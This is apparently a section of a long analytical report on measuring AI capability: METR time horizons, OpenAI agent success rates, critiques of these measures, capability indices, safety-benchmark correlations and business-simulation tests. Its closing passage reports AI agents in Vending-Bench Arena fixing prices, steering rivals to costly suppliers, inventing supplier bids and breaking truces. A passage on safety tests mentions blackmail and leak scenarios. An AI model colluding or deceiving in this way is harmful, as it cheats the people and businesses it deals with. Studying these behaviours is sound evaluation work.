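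In its November update, OpenAI estimated that its agents' completion rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

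Agents did better at communication and analysis than at building things. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a rate of 29% for creating the environments used to train and test models. OpenAI's researchers also complained of poor research judgement and of work that looked finished but needed substantial correction.

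Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that figures like these show that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He calculates an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which released a similar chart. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. He puts the benchmark-based estimates at 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one, and argues that the gap is growing.

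The two kinds of data differ in several ways that affect the comparison:

| | METR's task suite | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | Mostly timed attempts by people new to the project, with expert estimates for the rest | An estimate of how long a person would take |
| Success | A program checks the result | An AI classifier judges the outcome, and OpenAI leaves out uncertain cases |
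| Choice of tasks | Every model attempts the same tasks | Researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change |
| Faulty tasks | METR tries to repair or remove them | Impossible requests and broken tools can lower the success rate |

The difference in human time could account for much of Naam's gap. He acknowledges that an expert in a particular field often works much faster than the skilled programmers METR timed, and expects a difference of up to tenfold. In METR's own experiment, the difference was between 5-fold and 18-fold. Naam's ratio of 33 also relies on a projection of what METR would measure for current models, based on their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The strongest result he gives from METR itself is an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, 15 times his figure for OpenAI. If OpenAI's estimates refer to people who know the code well, the difference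 in familiarity could explain nearly all of that 15-fold gap. The gap would still matter, because a company planning to replace or assist its own staff needs to know how agents compare with them.

Whether the gap is growing depends on the success rate one chooses. The curve METR uses can also give a rough horizon from OpenAI's published rates, if tasks of two to four hours count as 2.8 hours and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours:

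| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | about 51 minutes | about 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The 80% values are less certain because they come from extending the curve far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data. But they are consistent with Naam's observation that progress at high reliability has been slow. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much more likely to complete long tasks, but not much more reliable on short ones.

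Even with these success rates, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae. An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if its user can easily spot the failures. Neither METR's horizon nor OpenAI's success rate measures how easy failures are to spot.

### Witkin's critique

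Witkin's conclusion is harsher than Naam's. He argues that METR's chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace human knowledge workers, and that it is hard to name anything substantial it does show. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks in the original study. Witkin thinks METR should have treated this as its main result, because those tasks are closer to real software work.

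Publishing that figure more prominently would have given readers a more cautious picture of AI models in early 2025. But the figure doesn't measure real work either, because those tasks are still scored automatically and have few of the 16 messy features. It also describes models that newer ones have long surpassed. Progress was similar on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, so a chart of the messier half would have been lower but risen at a similar pace.

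Witkin also objects that models may have seen the answers during training. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. He matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original study to METR's descriptions and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks with private solutions. Exposure to the answers is a serious concern for individual scores. Barry found that excluding METR's public tasks shortened the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by about 40%, but a model that relied mainly on memorised answers would have lost much more.

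Witkin criticises METR for timing a small and biased sample of people. He also thinks that paying them $50 to $100 an hour gave them a reason to work slowly.

The bonuses weaken that argument. Anyone who completed a task got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average number of hours people took, and the fastest person got a further bonus of their full hourly rate times that average. On a task that took four hours on average, an engineer paid $80 an hour would earn an extra $320 for being fastest, and would have to waste four hours to make up for losing it. People with no hope of being fastest still had an incentive to work slowly. If they did, all the horizons are too long, but the growth rate is wrong only if people slowed down proportionally more on longer tasks. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling times barely changed when the human times varied, which supports treating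 the length of the horizons and their growth rate separately.

Witkin is right that a time horizon in hours does not describe what AI models can do in an ordinary job. But he goes too far in concluding that the chart shows almost nothing, because models did make large, repeated gains on a set of hard technical problems.

### Fourteen tasks with public topics

*How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to about four in 2025, and that only 14 tasks in the original suite took humans between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at around 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours but none of the six that took two to four. Those six were mostly cybersecurity contests, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. The critique suggests that Anthropic may have held back the model's cybersecurity skills for safety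 reasons, in which case its horizon partly reflected a policy decision. This is speculation, but with only six tasks, a weakness in one subject can have a large effect on the measured horizon.

METR has also published a description of each HCAST task, so developers know which subjects the suite covers. They could write or buy practice problems on those subjects, and one or two extra successes would lengthen the horizon considerably. The critique does not accuse any company of doing this on purpose. Developers already want models that are good at cybersecurity and machine learning, and OpenAI has openly trained its coding models for such work. The suite therefore measures progress in the areas where companies are trying hardest, and a reader may mistake it for progress in all areas.

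Training on a subject is different from memorising answers. A model that has practised many security contests may be able to solve new ones, so a high score is evidence of that skill. It is weaker evidence of skill in subjects the developer has not concentrated on. Keeping the solutions private prevents memorisation but does not stop a developer from training on the subject. Such training would raise scores less if the tasks covered more subjects.

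One of the original study's authors disagreed with some of the critique but agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was among the main reasons people overrate the time horizon. A METR employee, speaking personally, responded to the further claim that the curve itself produces the exponential trend. The employee's explanation was that task lengths are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, so each extra percentage point in a model's raw score multiplies the horizon by a similar factor, and that these scores rise at a roughly steady rate.

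This answers the claim about the curve, but it also shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon. Another commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly double the horizon of GPT-5, though it scored 75% on the suite and GPT-5 scored 70%.

The critique also questioned whether human time predicts success once the very short tasks are removed. A commenter found that without those tasks, average success still fell by about 7.6 percentage points for each doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 points in the full suite. But human time explained much less of the variation, with R² falling from 0.83 to 0.51. A METR researcher replied that a narrower range of task lengths lowers R² even if the relationship between length and success is the same.

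METR has enlarged the suite since then, but the best models have moved beyond the one-to-four-hour range, and the shortage is now in longer tasks. In early 2026, METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours to something like eight or 20.

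## Whether one number can stand for capability across fields

A narrow task suite could still be a good measure of general capability if models' time horizons in other fields were about as long as in software, or at least grew at the same pace. In July 2025, METR applied its method to benchmarks that other groups had built. It found that time horizons grew at similar rates in several technical fields but differed greatly in length.

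### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses nine existing benchmarks, with almost no new testing. Each benchmark had public scores for many leading models and some indication of how long its tasks take people.

Where a benchmark reported results for individual tasks, or separately for easy and hard ones, METR could estimate both a model's horizon and how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which fits many combinations of horizon and rate of decline. For these, METR assumed the average rate of decline from its own suite, where the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.8 each time task length doubles. It then looked for the horizon that would produce the published score.

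On METR's tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method. It is less accurate on tasks where difficulty rises with human time at a different rate. In LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, difficulty rises much faster, so the shortcut overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Field | Benchmarks or data | 50% time horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
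|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics and programming | GPQA, MATH, mock AIME exams, LiveCodeBench, METR's own suite | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla's driving software | Not comparable, because METR used a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | No meaningful value | No meaningful value |

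Models' time horizons on METR's own suite were about 100 minutes and had doubled about every four months since 2024, which was typical of the technical fields. But the same models' horizons on computer desktop tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter.

METR puts computer use about two years behind the technical fields. That is consistent with a 50-fold gap in time horizons, which is about 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at four months per doubling. Poor tools could explain part of the gap. The OSWorld paper traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure.

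The human times behind these results are much less reliable than METR's usual ones. For the MATH benchmark, Thomas Kwa timed himself on sample questions. For the AIME, a competition for strong school students, METR estimated how long test-takers should spend on each question and assumed that a strong contestant's chance of success falls from 98% on the easiest question to 10% on the hardest. METR considers the result from any single benchmark fairly noisy and relies on the overall pattern.

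The method did not work for video questions because accuracy fell too slowly as videos got longer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video.

METR then checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relationship between length and success, using a benchmark that marks the segments needed for each answer. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell by less than one percentage point with each doubling in the length of those segments, which could have been chance. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video. The time a person takes to answer might still predict difficulty, because people can skip through a long video quickly, but METR found no data on those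 times.

METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. However, all the evidence except the driving data comes from benchmarks, which METR expects to be easier than real work in the same field. People also tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. The driving data come from actual use, and they show the slowest growth. This is only one case, and driving differs from office work in many other ways, but it gives some reason to doubt that the growth seen on benchmarks carries over to real work. METR also notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, whose key skills hardly appear in any of these benchmarks.

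### Cybersecurity

Newer horizons come mainly from cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a suite of tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports 80% time horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that a model processes) per task. Under these conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

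In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons over a similar period, so the two suites give close results.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, but AISI could not say by how much because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

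An independent study by the firm Lyptus Research found similar growth in offensive cybersecurity. The firm tested ten security professionals and estimated that AI time horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours in this study, while METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

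A year earlier the gap had been much larger. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters recalls that his first study, in June 2025, gave the best models a 50% horizon of six minutes, when METR's suite put OpenAI's o3 at about two hours. Yet his doubling time of roughly five months was close to the others. Many of his human times were the fastest team's times in hacking contests. In the discussion of *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), Peters agreed that this could explain much of the difference from METR, since fast human times shorten every model's horizon.

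Horizons from different studies can differ by a factor of 20, partly because the researchers timed different people, but the doubling times agree fairly well. This agreement is weaker evidence about distant fields, because cybersecurity is already one of the three main subjects in METR's suite.

### Scores that rise and fall together

The broader case for a single number is that AI models with high scores on one benchmark tend to have high scores on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed a similar pattern in people's results on mental tests, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence" was responsible. If one underlying ability drives AI performance in every field, a software time horizon could indicate how capable models are in fields METR never tested.

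Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank the models they share. The median correlation is 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI uses this agreement to build the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Each model *m* has a capability C, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D and a slope α:

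expected score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve that METR also uses. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. Models don't all have to take every benchmark, as long as there is enough overlap to compare them. Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and this determines the other values.

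Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) examines what such an index leaves out. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first sum, or component, accounts for about half the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well on all the benchmarks.

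Not all models had scores on every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with values from models that had similar scores on other benchmarks. This may make the benchmarks look somewhat more alike than they are.

A second component was at the edge of statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which suggested the name "Claudiness". The remaining components were no larger than chance would produce.

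Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs many seemingly unrelated tasks, and a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

The difference matters a great deal for untested abilities. In the deep world, a model with a longer software horizon has probably also become better at, say, negotiation, whereas in the contingent world this follows only if developers have worked on negotiation too. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data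 may be stronger evidence, although training on that data could also generalise well.

### From correlation to coverage

When two abilities have a correlation of 0.8, predictions of one from the other can be less accurate than the correlation suggests. The square of 0.8 is 0.64, so one ability accounts for 64% of the variance in the other. The remaining 36% leaves a standard deviation of √0.36, or 60%, of the original.

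Suppose software ability has a correlation of 0.8 with a second ability, and a model is one standard deviation above average in software. The best guess for its second ability is 0.8 standard deviations above average. If the abilities follow a normal distribution, the 95% range runs from about 0.4 below average to 2.0 above, and there is about a 9% chance that the model is below average in the second ability. At a correlation of 0.68, Epoch AI's median across categories, the standard deviation in the second ability among models with the same software score is still 73% of that among all models.

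Release dates can also make two otherwise unrelated abilities correlate. If both improve steadily over time, and release date accounts for 80% of the variance in each, they will correlate at 0.8 even if they are uncorrelated among models released on the same day. Among models whose release dates are only a third as spread out, the variance due to release date falls to a ninth, and the correlation drops to about 0.3.

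Epoch AI warns about this effect and gives METR's time horizon as an example, because its data run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order. But a benchmark that covers only models since December 2024 may rank a different model first than other benchmarks do.

If two abilities have risen together for years, one can help forecast the other as long as whatever drives both continues. But that correlation is weak support for inferring a new model's strength in one field from its result in another, because the models a safety evaluator wants to compare were usually released around the same time.

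The absence of some abilities from the data is a more serious problem than either of these. The first component is calculated only from the scores in the table, so it would be just as large whether or not an untested ability correlated with the tested ones. In Epoch AI's analysis, the 12 benchmarks that carry 80% of the component's weight mostly cover science, mathematics, programming, games and reasoning puzzles, and none requires a model to persuade anyone or negotiate.

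The number of factors (underlying abilities inferred from correlations) also depends on which tests are analyzed. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds a single factor that explains 75% of the variance across ten widely used benchmarks and 156 models. The paper describes this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, since many of them test the same thing.

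*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier analysis by Burnell and colleagues, which used 29 models and found three factors: language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, so a factor can partly reflect differences in size between models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that covered most aspects of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set.

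### Creativity and safety

Analyses that go beyond the usual technical tests have mixed results. *AGC-Bench* (2026) examines creativity in six domains and finds that a single factor explains 81.5% of the variance between 83 models. After the part that fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) could explain was removed, a factor still accounted for 76.8%. Creative abilities therefore seem to rise and fall together for reasons a reasoning test doesn't fully capture, which could include the models' release dates.

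Safety tests have much less in common. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and analysed the 134 with complete scores. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses harmful requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests whose harm depends on the context.

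Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that only looked dangerous, so scores on the two kinds of test were negatively correlated, at between −0.67 and −0.77 for two of the main refusal benchmarks.

Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024) showed that apparent progress on safety can be hard to separate from progress in capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) combined two tests of knowledge into one score and compared it with how AI agents behaved. Models with higher knowledge scores succeeded more often at simulated retail tasks (a correlation of +0.60 across 20 models), but avoided blackmail or leaks less often in fictional scenarios (−0.44 across 21).

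The second figure is tentative. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once on each benchmark, and their study shows that small samples can mislead. Two safety benchmarks seemed to conflict among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 among 18 models.

*PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between a model's safe behaviour and its rating on LMArena, where users vote for the answers they prefer. The benchmark measures propensity, which is how often a model does something when it could, rather than whether it can.

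A capability index is therefore a poor substitute for tests of how a model chooses to behave. But a weak correlation with propensity does not show that the ability to do harm is unrelated to general capability, because a model that could blackmail someone skilfully but never does would count as safe in these tests. Finding out whether harmful abilities belong to the general factor would require tests in which models try their best at harmful tasks.

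### Is difficulty one thing?

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), an essay on forecasting with METR's measure, raises a more basic objection to a common scale. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it seems meaningless to say that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard. Problems can be hard because they need enormous physical effort, persuasion or new scientific ideas, and hours may not be a sensible unit for comparing them.

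The essay also argues that tests with known solutions favour current AI, because their tasks are easy to train on and tend to be closer to existing knowledge than, say, inventing a new machine-learning method. According to the essay, using METR's tasks to predict when AI will transform the world is like using Stone Age canoeing records to predict the Moon landing.

The best reply in the discussion was that METR's case is empirical and doesn't need a theory of difficulty. Researchers trust scaling laws, the regular improvement in a language model's text prediction as it grows, because the pattern has held and has accompanied improvement on many other tasks. They had no proof from first principles that this would happen. Another commenter added that a measure can be useful for AI models even if it doesn't make sense for people, because the models' abilities may have quite different limits.

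This answers the Shannon example well, since a proxy can predict well even if its unit is odd, and METR's cross-domain study found a similar pattern in several fields. It does less to address the concern about benchmarks, because nearly all the fields in that study also used tasks with known answers. The essay's author accepts that the measure may prove predictive, but considers the evidence weaker than for scaling laws. One reader who examined METR's checks thought they made it somewhat more likely that doubling times are similar across domains. But he thought they gave almost no information about how well models would perform at a given date on the abilities that worried him, such as taking over the world.

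The order of tasks from easiest to hardest can also differ between people and AI. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to place people and models on the same scale as Epoch AI's index. Because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, it also tries a version with four separate skills. A strong general factor among models does not remove this problem, because models resemble each other far more than they resemble people.

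### A scale without fixed intervals

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, accepts that one axis summarises benchmark results reasonably well, but denies that the distances along it mean anything. A student who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but nobody would conclude that the first is 50% better. Temperature is measured on an interval scale, where each extra degree is the same amount of extra heat. AI capability would need a scale like this before anyone could say that it was growing exponentially or slowing down.

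Epoch AI's index uses the S-shaped curve to convert benchmark scores into distances, so going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Epoch AI found that straight lines cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about equally well. Lewis considers the choice of curve shape fairly minor for the overall trend. He is more concerned that every benchmark has to follow the same curve, and that people keep designing new benchmarks around what current models are starting to do.

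Lewis argues that hours have a similar problem, though they look more solid. Each six-percentage-point gain in a model's score on METR's suite roughly doubles its horizon. He suggests that this comes from how people work, because each step up in difficulty may multiply the time a person needs. A model that improves by equal steps would then have an exponentially growing horizon.

Treating capability as proportional to time horizon leads to strange conclusions. METR's corrected 50% horizons are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The 426-minute gain between them would then be a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

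The time horizon is easiest to defend as a measure of task length rather than of capability in general. A doubling in hours then remains true however capability is defined. Labour is also priced by the hour, so the length of a task has practical meaning. One commenter argued that Epoch AI's steady line and METR's exponential curve express the same progress in different units. Another pointed out that engineers routinely use imperfect measures, provided they keep checking whether those measures predict the outcome they need.

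Lewis argues that time horizons are only loosely linked to economic value. In METR's own studies, he notes, AI's effect on software engineers' productivity went from about −20% to +20%, with many caveats, while horizons rose from about one hour to about five. He prefers specific questions, such as how many cyberattacks AI causes, and economic measures, such as revenue or unemployment. These have a clearer meaning, but the answers often come too late to serve as a warning.

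Some conclusions hold despite his objection. Stretching or compressing the scale does not change which model is ahead, when models passed a given level, or the two-year delay between mathematics and computer use. It can, however, change whether progress appears to speed up.

Both Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons show an apparent acceleration in 2024, so each seems to confirm the other. Lewis suggests the same flaw could have affected both. Models trained to reason step by step appeared around then, and so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning. In Epoch AI's data, benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do. Similar progress in ability would then produce larger gains in scores, and the index might count some of these gains as extra capability.

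METR's original suite has a similar division between its very short, single-step tasks and the longer ones from HCAST. Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 50-step task about 36% of the time, while one that does so 99% of the time completes it about 61% of the time. Scores began to rise faster once models had passed roughly 25%, which is where the division falls.

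Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, since the data would look the same if model progress had accelerated while benchmarks also became sharper. Using only the HCAST tasks would avoid combining different task sets, but would leave little progress from before 2023 to compare with.

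## How much planning a long task tests

A long task can require an AI agent to choose a plan, carry out its steps, keep track of the state of the work, and revise the plan when something fails. METR calculates a time horizon from whether each run passed, so a longer horizon doesn't show which of these abilities improved. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks and grouped much of the work into similar categories. They found that a pass-or-fail result alone becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

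METR requires that a long task not split into independent parts, which is some reason to think its tasks test planning. In METR's standard example, each repair exposes a new fault, so nobody can list the steps at the start. The agent has to choose what to try next based on what it has already tried, which takes memory and revision as well as planning.

But the rule guarantees only that the parts depend on each other. A long recipe meets the rule because each step needs the result of the one before, but a cook who follows it plans very little. Among METR's tasks, making a trading program thirty times faster probably takes more planning than converting data files. For both tasks, the calculation uses only the time a human takes and the agent's success rate.

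### Four agents and one task

Suppose a job takes 100 steps and any uncorrected error ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the job with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. There are several ways to raise that to 90%:

| Agent | Steps in its plan | Steps that go wrong | Errors it repairs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 1 in 100 | None | 37% |
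| More careful | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | None | 90% |
| Better at recovering | 100 | 1 in 100 | 9 in 10 | 90% |
| Better planner | 10 | 1 in 100 | None | 90% |

Only the last agent has a better plan, but a pass rate cannot tell it apart from the two above it.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this arithmetic into a horizon measured in steps:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

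Here *p* is the chance of getting each step right, *s* is the required success rate, and *H* is the number of steps the agent can complete at that rate. Like Ord's half-life model, the formula assumes a constant risk of failure and no recovery. The 50% horizon is 69 steps when *p* is 99% and 693 steps when it is 99.9%. Raising *p* by only another 0.05 percentage points, to 99.95%, doubles the horizon to about 1,386 steps. That increase in *p* would barely show on a test of single steps, so Sinha and colleagues argue that slow progress on short tests is compatible with exponential growth in METR's horizons.

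### When the plan is supplied

Sinha and colleagues then tested execution without planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. With the plan in the instructions and the necessary knowledge in the dictionary, the model only had to carry out the steps.

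When given one word per turn and not allowed to write out their reasoning, all but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect on the first step. Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the smaller ones also had all the knowledge the task needed.

The models also became less accurate as they went on, contrary to the formula's assumption. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models handled a long, correct record well, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained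 to continue text plausibly will continue a pattern of errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not show the effect.

A further test gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply an accuracy of about 99.99% per step and Claude's about 99.95%. That difference of 0.04 percentage points would account for the fivefold difference in length, with no difference in planning.

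METR would not count this sum as a long task, since several people could each add up part of the list. An agent with METR's usual tools could also write a short program to compute it. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent has many possible actions and more than one plan may be correct. Their experiment shows that execution alone can limit the length of task a model can complete, but not how much of the growth in METR's horizons came from better execution.

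### Running a simulated business

Business simulations test planning more directly, because the agent has to decide what to do as well as do it, and a better strategy earns more money. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put each AI agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It had to find suppliers, order products by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. Each job is easy, but a run typically used about 25 million tokens, and the agent could see only the latest 30,000 at any time. It could save information for later in a notepad and databases.

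Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, but only $476 in its worst. In its best run, it tracked daily sales and found that it sold more at weekends. In its shortest run, it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. It then tried to contact the FBI because the daily fee kept coming out of its account.

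That run began with a mistake about the state of the business, and the agent never recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the agent's context window filled up, so running out of space doesn't seem to explain them. The only human participant finished with $844 after five hours, but one person is too small a sample for a useful comparison.

In *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs its vending machine for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and demands for refunds. Andon Labs, which created both tests, lists average final balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 and $10,937 for Claude Opus 4.7 on its *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. GPT-6 Astra reached about a quarter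 of that, but nobody has shown that a typical person would find such a strategy.

The gap suggests that current models could run this business much better, but the final balance doesn't separate poor planning from poor execution. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the two easier to separate by recording many aspects of an agent's decisions. The agent manages 20 machines for 180 simulated days, with a shared warehouse, 1,372 products to choose from and a fee of 35 yuan for each visit to a machine. The paper compares five AI models with a simple program that estimates demand from the past 30 days and restocks the machines weekly.

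The program turned 40,000 yuan into 211,000. GPT-6.1 Sol did better, with an average of 309,000, while the other four models finished with between 92,000 and 148,000. A program never forgets its stock levels or skips a step, so part of its advantage over those four may have come from execution. But the runs that Shi and colleagues describe also contain plainly bad decisions:

- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid for a visit to add four items to a machine that had made about 5 yuan in gross profit since its visit the day before.
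- Kimi K3 saw that the warehouse held 4,701 items and tried to restock seven sites, without checking which products it had. The simulator rejected all 49 of its requests.
- In another run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times in about a month, although it already had more than 2,000 units of one of them that was not selling.
- GLM-5.3-Flash requested more of a product than the warehouse held, corrected the mistake, and made the same request again five days later.

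These are failures to weigh costs, keep track of the state and learn from feedback. Shi and colleagues chose them as illustrations and do not claim to know how common they are. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on. This might mean that the agents' strategies did not improve, but demand and stock levels had also changed by then, so the slower growth is not enough to show this.

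Even the winner, GPT-6.1 Sol, set prices poorly. With the same products and stock, better prices would have earned it an estimated 30 yuan more per machine per day, compared with 1 to 4 yuan for the other models. If that estimate is right, it would have earned about 109,000 yuan more over the whole run, roughly a third of its final assets.

Simulations leave out much of what makes a real business hard. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AI models invent their own businesses and run them in the real world. One of these businesses, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177, and another, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two and lost $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so these results are weak evidence about the models' planning.

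### Planning against rivals

Planning is harder when other players respond to what the agent does, a situation METR's suite doesn't include. In Vending-Bench Arena, several AI agents run competing vending machines at the same location and can negotiate with each other. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing agreement that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers and sold them chocolate bars at a markup when they badly needed stock.

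In a later test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed over a simulated year. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids and broke truces.

An agent can profit from such a move only if it anticipates how a rival will respond, and repairing a program seldom requires that. The agents were trying to make money, so their behavior is better evidence of strategic skill than of hidden aims. It is also hard to turn into a general measure, since an agent may win because it plans well or because its rivals are gullible. Vending Times reports Opus 5's winning balance as $11,182, but this matches its score on the single-player leaderboard, so it may not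 be an Arena result.

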